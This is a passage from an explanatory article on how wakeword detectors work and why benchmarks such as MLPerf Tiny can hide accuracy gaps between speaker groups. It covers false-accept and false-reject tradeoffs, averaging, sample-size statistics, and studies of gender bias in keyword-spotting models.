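# Why benchmarks miss biases and other failures until outsiders test the system

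## What are wakeword detectors and benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers and companies use to compare systems. A system's score reflects only the examples in the test and the errors the test counts. If the test leaves out children's voices, noisy kitchens, and how often people have to repeat themselves, a system can do badly on all of these and still get a high score.

Wakeword detectors are useful for studying this problem because their task is so narrow. A wakeword is the word or phrase that activates a voice device, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", and the detector is the program that continuously checks whether someone has just said it. Researchers treat this as a form of keyword spotting, which means detecting any of a small set of spoken words in audio. *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile* (Hutiri, Ding and colleagues, 2022) points out that the correct answers are known exactly,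 because the person either said the word or did not. A detector's failures for some speakers therefore can't be blamed on wrong labels.

### From the microphone to the decision

When someone says "Hey Siri" to a phone, the microphone in the detector that Apple describes measures the sound wave 16,000 times a second, a figure called the sample rate. Many small devices can take only 8,000 measurements a second, which loses the higher frequencies in a voice.

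Software then cuts the stream into short, overlapping frames, typically 20 to 40 milliseconds long, so that a sound at the edge of one frame falls well inside the next. For each frame, it measures the sound's energy at each frequency and groups the frequencies into bands that roughly follow human hearing, narrow for low pitches and wide for high ones. The logarithm of the energy in each band gives the log Mel features, which describe how loud each band is. Some detectors compress these features further into Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), about a dozen numbers that describe the overall shape of the loudness across the bands. Hutiri and colleagues found that both the sample rate and the type of feature can change the gap in accuracy between male and female speakers.

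*OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica that examines 1.5 seconds of sound at a time. The detector receives this sound as 29 frames of 13 numbers each, or 377 numbers in total, compared with 24,000 in the raw recording at 16,000 samples a second.

A small neural network takes the features and produces a score. Apple's network does this in two steps. It first estimates, for every frame, how likely each of about twenty sound classes is: the successive pieces of "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech. A second step then adds up the evidence that the pieces came in the right order:

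F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for the i-th piece of the phrase at frame t, s(i) is a penalty for staying on the same piece, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous piece. The running total F is therefore the score of the best-fitting route through the pieces, and its value for the last piece peaks just after the speaker finishes the phrase.

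If the score passes the decision threshold, the device wakes. The survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a detector with overlapping windows can count one spoken word twice, while one with short separate windows can split the word so that neither half scores high enough. Most systems therefore combine scores over time before they decide.

Many products add a second check. Alexa devices start sending audio to Amazon's servers once the detector on the device fires, and a larger system there checks for the wakeword again. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification* gives "Alex", "election" and "Alexis" as examples of words that might set off a device by mistake. When the server finds such a case, it signals the device to close the audio stream. Amazon's *Functional Requirements for AVS Products* requires voice-activated products with Alexa built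 in to support this check. In a later design, Apple runs all the stages on the device instead of in the cloud if the hardware is recent enough. In both designs, the later stages only examine sound that the first detector let through, so they can cancel a mistaken activation but can't recover a wakeword that the first detector missed.

That first detector has to be very small because it runs all day, often on a battery, waiting for the user to speak. It also has to run on the device if the device is to send nothing before it hears the wakeword. Apple's early version ran a network with five layers of 32 units on a low-power auxiliary chip. Only when that network detected a possible wakeword did it wake the main processor, which ran a larger network with layers of 192 units. The Telefónica model has 145,600 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*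 (2020), a study of smart speakers, found that the model for the wakeword "Computer" on an Amazon Echo took up less than 2 megabytes but still used about half of the processor's time. Machine learning on hardware this limited has its own benchmark suite, MLPerf Tiny.

### False accepts and false rejects

A detector can fail by not responding when someone says the wakeword (a false reject) or by waking the device when nobody said it (a false accept). Developers usually measure false rejects as a share of attempts and false accepts per hour of listening, because background sound such as television doesn't divide naturally into attempts.

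Raising the decision threshold reduces false activations but makes the detector miss more wakewords. The invented figures below describe one detector tested on 200 spoken wakewords and 100 hours of other sound.

| Decision threshold | False rejects (of 200 attempts) | False accepts (in 100 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 (2%) | 300 (3 an hour) |
| 0.5 | 10 (5%) | 50 (1 every 2 hours) |
| 0.7 | 24 (12%) | 10 (1 every 10 hours) |
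| 0.9 | 70 (35%) | 1 |

The model is the same in every row, so a false-reject rate means little without the matching false-accept rate. Current papers usually fix one and report the other. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a trial set of recordings to choose the threshold that gave the fewest false rejects with at most 0.5 false accepts an hour. They then applied that threshold to new recordings. Their full-size model missed 4.51% of wakewords, with 0.47 false accepts an hour. A version with a smaller network missed 6.72% but had only 0.26 false accepts an hour, so part of the difference in misses may come from the choice of threshold.

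Developers tend to prefer a high threshold. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a device tuned to limit false accepts, because a user can repeat a missed wakeword but a mistaken activation drains the battery. López-Espejo and colleagues also treat false accepts as much more serious than false rejects, because a voice assistant may then send private speech to a server. One measure in their survey, the term-weighted value, gives false accepts more weight. It equals 1 − (false-reject rate + β × false-accept rate), with both rates as proportions and β sometimes set as high as 999.9.

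Repeating the wakeword is a less reliable remedy for people whom the detector often misses. If a device misses 5% of a person's attempts at random, it will miss two in a row about once in 400 tries. If it misses 35%, this happens about once in eight tries. The rate of double misses is probably higher in practice, because a voice that scored low the first time is likely to score low again. Apple's detector partly addresses this by becoming more sensitive for a few seconds after a near miss, but this only helps people whose first attempt came close.

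### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent a task and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. In practice, it helps to add the averaging method and the pass mark. Whoever designs the test has to choose the task, dataset, metric, averaging method and pass mark, and each choice also determines what the test ignores. The test by Kim and colleagues, which used recordings of the phrase "Hey Snips", is an example.

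| Part | In the "Hey Snips" test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find one phrase in a stream of speech | Other wakewords |
| Dataset | Existing recordings, joined end to end | Voices and rooms that nobody recorded |
| Metric | Share of wakewords missed; false accepts per hour | What each error costs the user |
| Averaging | One figure for all speakers together | Differences between speakers |
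| Pass mark | At most 0.5 false accepts an hour when setting the threshold | Results at other thresholds |

A badly chosen metric can make a useless system look good. López-Espejo and colleagues give an example in which one word in five is the keyword. A detector that catches half of the keywords and wakes on one in eight of the other words is right 80% of the time, and so is a detector that never wakes.

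Averaging can also hide a detector's failures on one speaker group (people who share an attribute such as age or accent). In the invented table, the detector missed 10 of 200 attempts at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that 160 of those attempts came from one group, with 2 misses, and 40 came from another, with 8 misses. The detector then fails the larger group about 1% of the time and the smaller group 20% of the time, but the benchmark result is 5%. Only a disaggregated evaluation, which gives results for each group as well as the average, would show this difference.

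Such evaluations were uncommon in the research that sets the norms. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading computer vision and language processing conferences between 2017 and 2021. They found few results broken down by group and no fairness analyses. They attribute this partly to "input myopia", a habit in which researchers compare a model's prediction with the correct answer but ignore the input, along with any record of who was speaking or where.

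### What a test can leave out

Coverage is the share of relevant users, conditions and failure types that a test examines. It can fall short because the data leaves out some people or conditions, or because nobody has a metric for a relevant property.

The Telefónica test set has 47 speakers, but none are aged 20 or under and only one is over 50. López and colleagues left groups with fewer than 20 recordings out of their fairness results. This was statistically sensible, but it means the study has no result for older speakers or children, two of the groups for whom they say wakeword detection may be less reliable.

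Apple's developers first tested "Hey Siri" with recordings of people who happened to say the phrase while pressing the phone's button. Those people were all within arm's reach of the microphone, but the feature was supposed to work across a room, so the company made new recordings in kitchens, cars, bedrooms and restaurants. It made them with native speakers of each language, so they still didn't test how well the feature worked for people with foreign accents.

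Data from devices already in use don't fill such gaps well, because they leave out the attempts that the detector missed. Apple notes, for example, that its system did not capture attempts that failed to trigger it. If a detector rejects some group of speakers more often than others, that group will be underrepresented in the recordings it collects, and a test built from those recordings will understate the problem.

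More recordings do not reveal a failure that no metric measures. López and colleagues scored their detector with F1, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the wakewords caught, FP the false accepts and FN the false rejects. Swapping false accepts for false rejects leaves the score unchanged. When two speaker groups have different F1 scores, the score alone cannot show whether the device fails to wake for one group or wakes by mistake around it, which the paper lists among its limitations. Datasets also cannot help measure other properties, such as how many times a person repeats the wakeword before giving up, until somebody defines and counts them.

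### Unmeasured and unpublished

When there is no public figure for some property of a system, nobody may have measured it, or the developer may have measured it and not published the result. The first problem calls for a new test, and the second calls for disclosure.

Apple's article on its detector explains how the company sampled production data every week to estimate how often devices in use woke by mistake, but it doesn't give the weekly rates. False rejects were harder to measure. Apple estimated them partly from near misses on devices that its own development staff carried. Those estimates mainly reflect the voices around those devices, and the rate for speakers unlike Apple's staff may never have been measured.

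Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer skipped an evaluation or ran one and did not report it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with general-purpose AI models, from 0 to 3, for how much detail they gave on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. A zero meant that the report mentioned no evaluation, whether or not the developer had run one. The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and concluded that reliable methods for evaluating privacy and the working conditions of data labellers were often lacking. But developers had reported environmental cost fairly consistently in earlier years and then largely stopped. One interviewee said that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad, which leaves open whether they had kept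 measuring.

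## What do wakeword benchmarks measure, and what can a good score hide?

MLPerf Tiny is the industry's standard benchmark suite for machine learning on very small devices. Two of its five tests involve speech. In the keyword test, a model recognises single words in short recordings, and in the streaming test, it has to detect a wakeword in continuous sound. The other three tests cover images and machine noises. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, runs the suite and published its first results in 2021.

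The suite exists to compare hardware and software. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Janapa Reddi and colleagues, 2021) explains that buyers could not easily compare small devices because their makers use such different chips and programming tools. More than 50 organisations helped design a common test. According to MLCommons, the networks typically have fewer than a million parameters, and the devices can run them on less than 50 milliwatts.

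Companies can enter in two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model on the same data, so differences in the results come from the chip and the software. In the open division, entrants may change or retrain the model, and they don't have to reach the pass mark for accuracy.

### The keyword test

The keyword test uses recordings from a free collection that *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) introduced. Older collections were poorly suited to the task. LibriSpeech had 1,000 hours of people reading English aloud, but its labels marked whole sentences rather than words. TIDIGITS had 300 speakers saying digits in a quiet room, and it came under a commercial licence. The second version of Speech Commands has 105,829 recordings from 2,618 speakers, about 40 per speaker.

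In the test that Borras, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Open-Source FPGA-ML Codesign for the MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, most recordings last one second and contain one of 35 words. The model has to sort each recording into one of 12 classes: ten chosen words, "silence", and "unknown" for the other 25 words. Each speaker appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a model can't score well just by learning the test speakers' voices.

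In this test, the device receives features that another computer has already calculated, 49 frames of 10 numbers for each recording, so it doesn't process any sound itself. The model gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is its answer. To pass in the closed division, the device has to get at least 90% of 1,000 recordings right.

That pass mark prevents entrants from winning on speed with a model that no longer works. To fit a network on a small chip, engineers usually store its numbers with fewer digits, a step called quantization, which can reduce accuracy. The quantized reference model got 91.7% of the 1,000 recordings right, and Banbury and colleagues set the mark slightly lower to allow for different quantization methods. In the open division, where the mark does not apply, Borras and colleagues entered a network with its numbers stored in 3 bits, which scored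 82.5%.

Devices that pass are then compared on speed and energy. The test software loads a recording's features and runs the model repeatedly for at least ten seconds. It does this five times and reports the median number of runs per second. Entrants who also want an energy result attach a meter and report the energy per run in millionths of a joule.

The accuracy figure doesn't directly measure what a user of a wakeword device would want to know. The model always picks the highest-scoring class, so the test has no decision threshold and gives no rate of false accepts per hour. The figure also counts mistaking "left" for "right" the same as hearing a command in silence.

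### The streaming test

In 2021, Banbury and colleagues listed the lack of continuous sound as one of the suite's limitations. MLCommons added a streaming wakeword test in version 1.3, released on 17 September 2025.

The wakeword is "Marvin", which MLCommons chose because Speech Commands has more recordings of it than of any other word with several syllables that isn't a number. The test plays a 20-minute stream, assembled from existing recordings, that contains 50 instances of "Marvin" along with music, other speech and traffic noise. The device signals each time it detects the word, and a detection counts only if it comes within one second of the word's end.

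*MLPerf™ Tiny Deep Learning Benchmarks for Embedded Devices Benchmarking Tutorial* shows that the tester copies the audio files to a memory card and a circuit board sends them to the device over a digital connection. The sound therefore never passes through a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone. Unlike the keyword test, this test includes the calculation of features. It also measures accuracy, speed and energy in a single run. *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) had criticised the suite for measuring energy in one set-up and accuracy and speed in another.

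To pass, a device can make at most 8 false accepts (false positives) and 8 false rejects (false negatives), according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* results page. MLCommons' article about the new version gives the limit on false rejects as 7. Eight false rejects out of 50 is a rate of 16%. Eight false accepts in 20 minutes is a rate of 24 an hour, far above the rates that developers quote for wakeword detectors elsewhere.

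| Where the figure comes from | False accepts | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the MLPerf Tiny streaming test | 8 in 20 minutes | 24 |
| Limit that Kim and colleagues used to set their threshold | 1 in 2 hours | 0.5 |
| Rate fixed in Picovoice's benchmark | 1 in 10 hours | 0.1 |
| Rate that Espressif reports for its detector | 1 in 12 hours | 0.08 |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the MLPerf stream packs a great deal of speech and noise into 20 minutes, while a device at home hears long stretches of quiet. Like the 90% mark, the limit of 8 is a check on the implementation, and MLCommons doesn't present it as good enough for a product. But a buyer who reads that a chip "passed the wakeword test" could easily assume it is.

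The two company figures in the table come from tests with a different purpose. Picovoice's *Wake Word Benchmark* compares detection software, including the company's own. It fixes the false-accept rate and counts misses in about 300 recordings from more than 50 speakers, with noise added. Espressif's *Benchmark* reports results by distance and noise for detectors that run on the company's chips. At both 1 metre and 3 metres, the detector caught 98% of wakewords in quiet and 94% with other people talking. Both companies have an interest in a good result, but the figures at least describe conditions a user would recognise.

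The streaming test is also short. A detector that misses 20% of all utterances of "Marvin" is worse than the limit allows, but it would still pass by luck in about 31% of such streams if each used 50 new recordings. Even if a detector made no false accepts in 20 minutes, its true false-accept rate could still be as high as about 9 an hour, for reasons given below.

The 2025 round had four entrants. MLCommons (2025) reported 70 results across the five tests, 27 of them for power. There is no sign of a 2026 round. In May 2026, the results on MLCommons' *MLPerf Tiny* page were still dated 17 September 2025.

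### What the results table leaves out

Each row of the results table names the company, device, processor, software and any special chip for neural networks. It also gives the device's results on each test, with links to the code and further details. Energy figures are optional. The table doesn't show how accuracy varied with the speaker's sex, age or accent, or for people with a speech impairment. It also doesn't give results by distance from the microphone or type of room. The tests couldn't measure those effects because the recordings go straight into the device as data.

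MLCommons notes that the Speech Commands speakers have diverse accents, but the test gives one accuracy figure for all of them. The dataset doesn't record the speakers' sex, so researchers who later wanted to compare men and women had crowd workers label the voices.

These omissions are mostly reasonable in a comparison of chips. Everyone in the closed division runs the same model, so a breakdown by speaker would look much the same in every row and would not help anyone choose a chip. The omissions become a problem when people use the score for another purpose, such as showing that small wakeword models work well.

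Companies mainly use the results to advertise speed and low energy use. Syntiant (2025), a chip maker, announced that its processor had the lowest energy use and the highest throughput in the new streaming test, and that it was busy only about 2% of the time. The announcement doesn't include the number of misses or false accepts. Jeremy Holleman, Syntiant's chief scientist, also co-chairs the group that develops the suite. Such overlap is common in industry standards, and the entrants and a review committee check every submission against the rules, but it means that the people who scrutinise the results are mostly hardware experts. Banbury and colleagues listed limitations related to streaming, feature calculation and the range of model types, but didn't mention differences between speakers. They also observed that nobody in the first round had changed the training data, even though the open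 division allowed it.

### How an average can hide a failing group

Overall accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share of the test:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ is the accuracy for the first group, w₁ is that group's share of the recordings, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose women made 29% of the recordings in a test and men made the rest. A model that is right 93% of the time for men and 83% of the time for women has an overall accuracy of 0.71 × 93% + 0.29 × 83% = 90.1%. It meets a 90% accuracy threshold, although it is wrong for women more than twice as often as for men (17% against 7%).

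The result also depends on who is in the test. If half of the product's users are women, the same model will be right only 88% of the time overall. Its accuracy for men and for women is unchanged, but the test included a smaller share of women, for whom it works badly.

The formula also gives the worst case. If the pass mark is T, the overall error rate can be at most 1 − T. A group with share w contributes w times its own error rate to that total. Even if the model makes no mistakes for anyone else, the group's error rate therefore can't exceed

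(1 − T) / w

or 100%, whichever is smaller. The table applies this to a pass mark of 90%.

| Group's share of the test | Highest error rate the group can have | Accuracy everyone else then needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 100% |
| 29% | 34.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 94.7% |

A model can fail completely for a group that makes up 5% of the test and still pass if it is right 94.7% of the time for everyone else. Most of the other rows are extreme cases, since no real model is perfect for everyone outside one group. They show which failures a pass rules out, and for small groups it doesn't rule out even complete failure.

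If the actual score is public, it can replace T in the formula. With the reference model's score of 91.7%, the highest possible error rate for a group that makes up 29% of the test falls to 28.6%. A higher score narrows the range of possible error rates for large groups, but only slightly for small ones. A model with 99% overall accuracy could still have a 20% error rate in a group that makes up 5% of the test.

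The same reasoning applies to the streaming test, which allows 8 misses among 50 wakewords. If 8 of the 50 came from children, a detector could miss all 8 and still pass.

In the closed division, the reference model got 917 of the 1,000 recordings right and an entrant needs 900, so quantization can add up to 17 errors and the entrant will still pass. Those 17 errors would lower overall accuracy by only 1.7 points, but if they all fell on a group with 50 recordings, that group's accuracy would drop by 34 points. There is no evidence that this has happened in MLPerf Tiny, but the published results wouldn't show it if it had. An uneven loss like this would be consistent with Hutiri and colleagues' finding that technical choices can affect men and women differently.

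Averages also influence what developers work on. Raising a model's accuracy from 60% to 90% for a group that makes up 5% of the test data adds 1.5 points to the overall score. Raising accuracy for everyone else by about 1.6 points adds the same amount, and will often be easier if recordings of the smaller group are hard to find.

One partial remedy is to give each group equal weight, whatever its share of the recordings. The model in the first example would then score (93% + 83%) / 2 = 88% and fail. Another remedy is to apply the pass mark to the worst group's score instead of the average. Both need labels that show which group each recording belongs to.

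### When nobody has labelled the group

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues described this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). They used the term "hidden stratification" for cases in which a labelled category contains unlabelled subgroups and a model does much worse on some of them.

One of their examples was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a large public collection of chest X-rays. Doctors treat many of these patients by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up in the image. The researchers separated the X-rays that showed a drain from those that didn't and measured the model's performance as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.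 An alert would be most useful for the patients on whom the model did worst, since those with a drain had already been diagnosed and treated.

The subgroup was defined by a medical detail that the labels left out, not by age or sex, and only someone who knew how hospitals treat the condition would have thought to look for it. According to the paper, such failures are especially likely when a subgroup is rare, is poorly labeled, differs only subtly from healthy cases, or tends to occur with a misleading feature such as the drain. Wakeword detection probably has similar subgroups, such as people who speak with a mask on or who have a cold.

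Later studies of chest X-rays also looked at groups of patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, found that models wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often in some groups, such as female patients and Black patients. Other researchers have developed methods that automatically search for subgroups on which a model fails, which helps when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

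### How many recordings a group result needs

Labels alone aren't enough, because results for small groups are uncertain. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent recordings wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 recordings, 5.9 points with 100 and 8.3 points with 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many recordings. The formula becomes unreliable when there are only a few errors, but it gives a rough estimate.

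By this measure, 1,000 recordings would be enough to reveal a large gap between large groups, if the recordings were all independent and somebody labeled them by group. In the example above, with 710 recordings of men and 290 of women, the gap of 10 points would have a margin of about 4.7 points.

Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. Researchers planning a comparison usually want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists (its "power"), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. To distinguish error rates p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

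n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If a detector misses 5% of wakewords from one group and 8% from another, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Independent recordings needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
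| 5% and 8% | about 1,055 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,150 |

A gap between 5% and 8% matters because one group would have to repeat itself 60% more often. Yet detecting it would take more recordings per group than the whole MLPerf Tiny accuracy check contains. Testing combinations of traits requires even more. Two sexes, three age bands and five accents make 30 groups, which would need about 31,650 recordings in total.

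These figures assume that every recording is independent, but a detector's results for one person's recordings tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of recordings by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of recordings per speaker, and ρ measures how similar one speaker's results are to each other. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different speakers, and 1 if the detector always gives the same result for a given speaker. The next table uses a ρ of 0.1, chosen for illustration, and again compares 5% with 8%.

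| Recordings per speaker | Design effect | Recordings needed per group | Speakers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 5 | 1.4 | about 1,480 | about 295 |
| 40 | 4.9 | about 5,170 | about 130 |

Speech Commands has an average of about 40 recordings per speaker. Collecting more recordings from the same people soon stops helping. With 10 speakers in a group and a ρ of 0.1, even an unlimited number of recordings would be worth no more than 100 independent ones. This is a problem for small studies like that of López and colleagues, whose test set had 47 speakers.

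Finding no failures in a group can also be misleading. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A detector that catches all 20 wakewords from older speakers in a test could therefore still miss up to about 15% of older speakers' wakewords outside it. A test would need about 300 attempts without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1%.

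The rule also works for false accepts, with hours in place of attempts. If mistaken activations occur at random, a detector that has none in t hours has a true rate of at most about 3/t per hour, which gives the figure of 9 an hour for a perfect 20-minute run. Confirming a rate below one in 10 hours would take 30 hours of sound without a mistaken activation, and each kind of background sound would need its own 30 hours.

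Comparing many groups creates the opposite risk, of finding gaps that aren't there. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a false gap, the chance of at least one false gap is about 64%. A surprising gap in one small group is therefore a reason to collect new recordings from that group before drawing conclusions.

Severe failures are much easier to find. If a detector misses 5% of wakewords from most people but half of those from one group, fewer than 20 recordings from that group and as many from other people, each by a different speaker, will usually show the difference. A researcher with a few dozen volunteers and no access to the company's data can find a failure that large, but can't show that a detector works equally well for everyone.

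## Do wakeword detectors work equally well for different speakers?

In laboratory tests, wakeword detectors often work better for some speakers than for others. Researchers have measured gaps between men and women, between children and adults, and, by far the largest, between people with and without a speech impairment. But nearly all of these tests used models that the researchers had trained themselves, or recordings that a company had commissioned. Research preprints appear to contain no measurements comparing how often a voice device on sale misses its wakeword for different groups of speakers.

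### Men and women in five collections of speech

Hutiri and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, which they released in March 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. It extended an experiment from *Characterising the Role of Pre-Processing Parameters in Audio-based Embedded Machine Learning* (2021), by Toussaint, Mathur and colleagues. Toussaint now publishes as Hutiri.

The team trained models on five collections of recorded single words. One was Speech Commands, and the other four came from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus, which contains words cut from sentences that volunteers read aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice project. Those four contained 200,628 recordings in English, 85,572 in German, 75,644 in French and 53,608 in Kinyarwanda, the most widely spoken language of Rwanda.

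Many Common Voice volunteers had stated their gender. Speech Commands had no such information, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to label every recording as male or female. The workers labeled 30% of the training recordings and 29% of the test recordings as female. They judged by voice alone, and the team warns that they may have mislabeled women with low voices and men with high ones.

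The models classified each recording as one of 35 words. As in MLPerf Tiny's keyword test, they had no decision threshold, and the results don't separate false rejects from false accepts.

For each collection, the team tried every combination of the settings an engineer might reasonably choose: six options for the number of frequency bands, six for the MFCC features (including not using them), four frame lengths, three amounts of overlap and two ways of smoothing the edges of a frame. Those 864 combinations, each used with two networks and two sample rates, gave 3,456 models per collection and 17,280 in total.

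### How the study measured bias

For each group i, the team compared the model's performance for that group with its overall performance:

biasᵢ = ln(performanceᵢ / performance overall)

The result is 0 if the group does as well as everyone together, positive if it does better and negative if it does worse. Adding up the sizes of these numbers, without their signs, gives what the team calls reliability bias:

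reliability bias = |bias₁| + |bias₂| + … + |biasₙ|

In the earlier example, the model is right 93% of the time for men, 83% for women and 90.1% overall. The men's term is ln(93/90.1), or about 0.032, and the women's is ln(83/90.1), or about −0.082. Adding their absolute values gives a reliability bias of about 0.114.

With two groups, the overall score cancels out as long as it lies between the two group scores, leaving ln(93/83), which is again 0.114. Small values are therefore easy to interpret. For example, 0.01 means that one group's score is about 1% higher than the other's.

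The measure compares success rates, although users mostly notice failures. Scores of 99% and 98% give a bias of about 0.01, even though one group experiences twice as many errors as the other. Scores of 60.6% and 60% give about the same bias, though the two groups' experiences are almost the same. The measure also doesn't show which group is worse off, and a developer could reduce it to zero by making the model worse for men until it was right only 83% of the time for everybody.

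The team measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for random guessing. They saw the same trends with four other accuracy metrics.

### What widened or narrowed the gap

Models trained on the German and French collections, and on the English words from Common Voice, were better at recognising men, while the Kinyarwanda models were better at recognising women. With Speech Commands, the larger of the two networks tended to recognise men better, and the smaller one tended to recognise women better.

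Language can't be the whole explanation, since the two English collections gave different patterns. They also differ in their words ("left" and "Marvin" in one, "however" and "school" in the other), and in who recorded them and how.

The choice of collection affected bias much more than any engineering decision. Figures from the study's analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a result among its possible causes, imply that the collection accounts for about 59% of the variation in bias across the 17,280 models, the network for about 0.9% and the sample rate for about 0.5%. About a third remains unexplained. Some of that may be chance, because the team trained one model per combination, and they cite other research in which fairness scores varied a lot between training runs.

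Within a collection, some choices still had a fairly consistent effect.

| Choice | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 samples a second instead of 16,000 | Lower | Usually wider, but narrower in Kinyarwanda |
| Smaller network | Lower | Usually a little wider |
| Log Mel features instead of MFCCs (small network, 8,000 samples a second) | Lower | Narrower in Speech Commands, Common Voice English and Kinyarwanda; wider in German and French |
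| More frequency bands, with log Mel features | Much lower | Narrower in Common Voice English and French, wider in Kinyarwanda, no clear trend in the others |

According to Hutiri and colleagues, developers' benchmarks often use 16,000 samples a second, even though many devices support only 8,000. Benchmarks may therefore test models at the sample rate where the performance gap between speakers is usually smaller.

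The feature type had an even less visible effect. With Speech Commands and the small network at the lower sample rate, log Mel features produced models that favoured women and MFCCs produced models that favoured men. The best models of each type were about equally accurate, so an engineer looking only at accuracy would not notice this difference.

The Kinyarwanda result is hard to interpret. The Kinyarwanda models were considerably less accurate than the others and worked better for women, although the training data had slightly more recordings of men (21,786 against 20,713). The collection also had roughly a tenth as many speakers as the others, so a few unusually clear or unclear voices could have produced the difference.

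### Shrinking the models

The team then tested pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. They pruned 169 of the most accurate and least biased models in 72 ways each, for 12,168 experiments in total. They varied how many weights they removed, how often they removed them, whether they did so gradually, and the learning rate, which controls how strongly the remaining weights adjust.

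Removing 20% or 50% of the weights typically had little effect on accuracy or bias, but removing more could make both much worse. In the most extreme setting, with 90% of the weights removed and the lowest learning rate, the median accuracy score fell by more than 0.5 and the median bias rose by 0.18. A bias of 0.18 means that the score for one sex is about 20% higher than for the other.

An ordinary benchmark would reveal these extreme cases, but not a small loss that mostly affects one group. Pruning widened the gap more for the small network and at the lower sample rate, the conditions closest to those on a cheap device.

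Pruning gradually was safer than removing the full share of weights at the start, and a higher learning rate of 0.001 was safer when removing more than half of the weights. Pruning did the least harm on the two English collections. It harmed German models more than French ones, although the German collection is 13% larger, and the team could not explain why.

They didn't test quantization, so the study leaves open whether it affects men and women differently in keyword spotting.

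### Choosing a less biased model

The main remedy that Hutiri and colleagues propose is for engineers to pick the least biased model among those within 1.5% of the best accuracy score, instead of the most accurate one. The table gives their results for Speech Commands.

| Network and sample rate | Most accurate model: accuracy score | Bias | Least biased within 1.5%: accuracy score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
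| Larger, 16,000 | 0.877 | 0.0120 | 0.872 | 0.0008 |
| Larger, 8,000 | 0.868 | 0.0098 | 0.861 | 0.0059 |
| Smaller, 16,000 | 0.804 | 0.0007 | 0.804 | 0.0007 |
| Smaller, 8,000 | 0.778 | 0.0410 | 0.775 | 0.0018 |

In the last row, bias falls by a factor of about 22 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selecting for low bias alone was a poor tradeoff because it reduced accuracy by 3% to 6%.

These improvements are probably smaller than they look. The Speech Commands test set has only about 1,500 recordings of women, so getting one more right or wrong changes the bias by about 0.0008, which is the entire remaining bias in the first row. By the usual margin of error, chance could produce a bias of about 0.02 in a test of this size even if a model worked equally well for both sexes. Only the starting figure of 0.041 is clearly above that. The team also seems to have used the same test recordings to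 pick the models and to report their bias. The lowest of several hundred noisy scores is low partly by luck, so the model with that score will probably show a larger gap with new speakers.

The advice to check bias among models that are otherwise equally good is still sensible, and a second test set would show how much of the gain is real. The team also narrowed down the settings worth trying, which cuts the number of models to train for each network and sample rate from 864 to 48. Each model takes only a couple of minutes to train.

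### Telefónica tests its own detector

The study by Hutiri's team covers ordinary words like "however" and "seven". The closest published comparison of men and women for a real wakeword is the 2026 study by López and colleagues at Telefónica, whose detector detects the phrase "OK Aura". The company had collected about 5,800 recordings from 546 people. The recordings include near misses such as "Hola Laura" and a Spanish sentence about preferring hockey to basketball.

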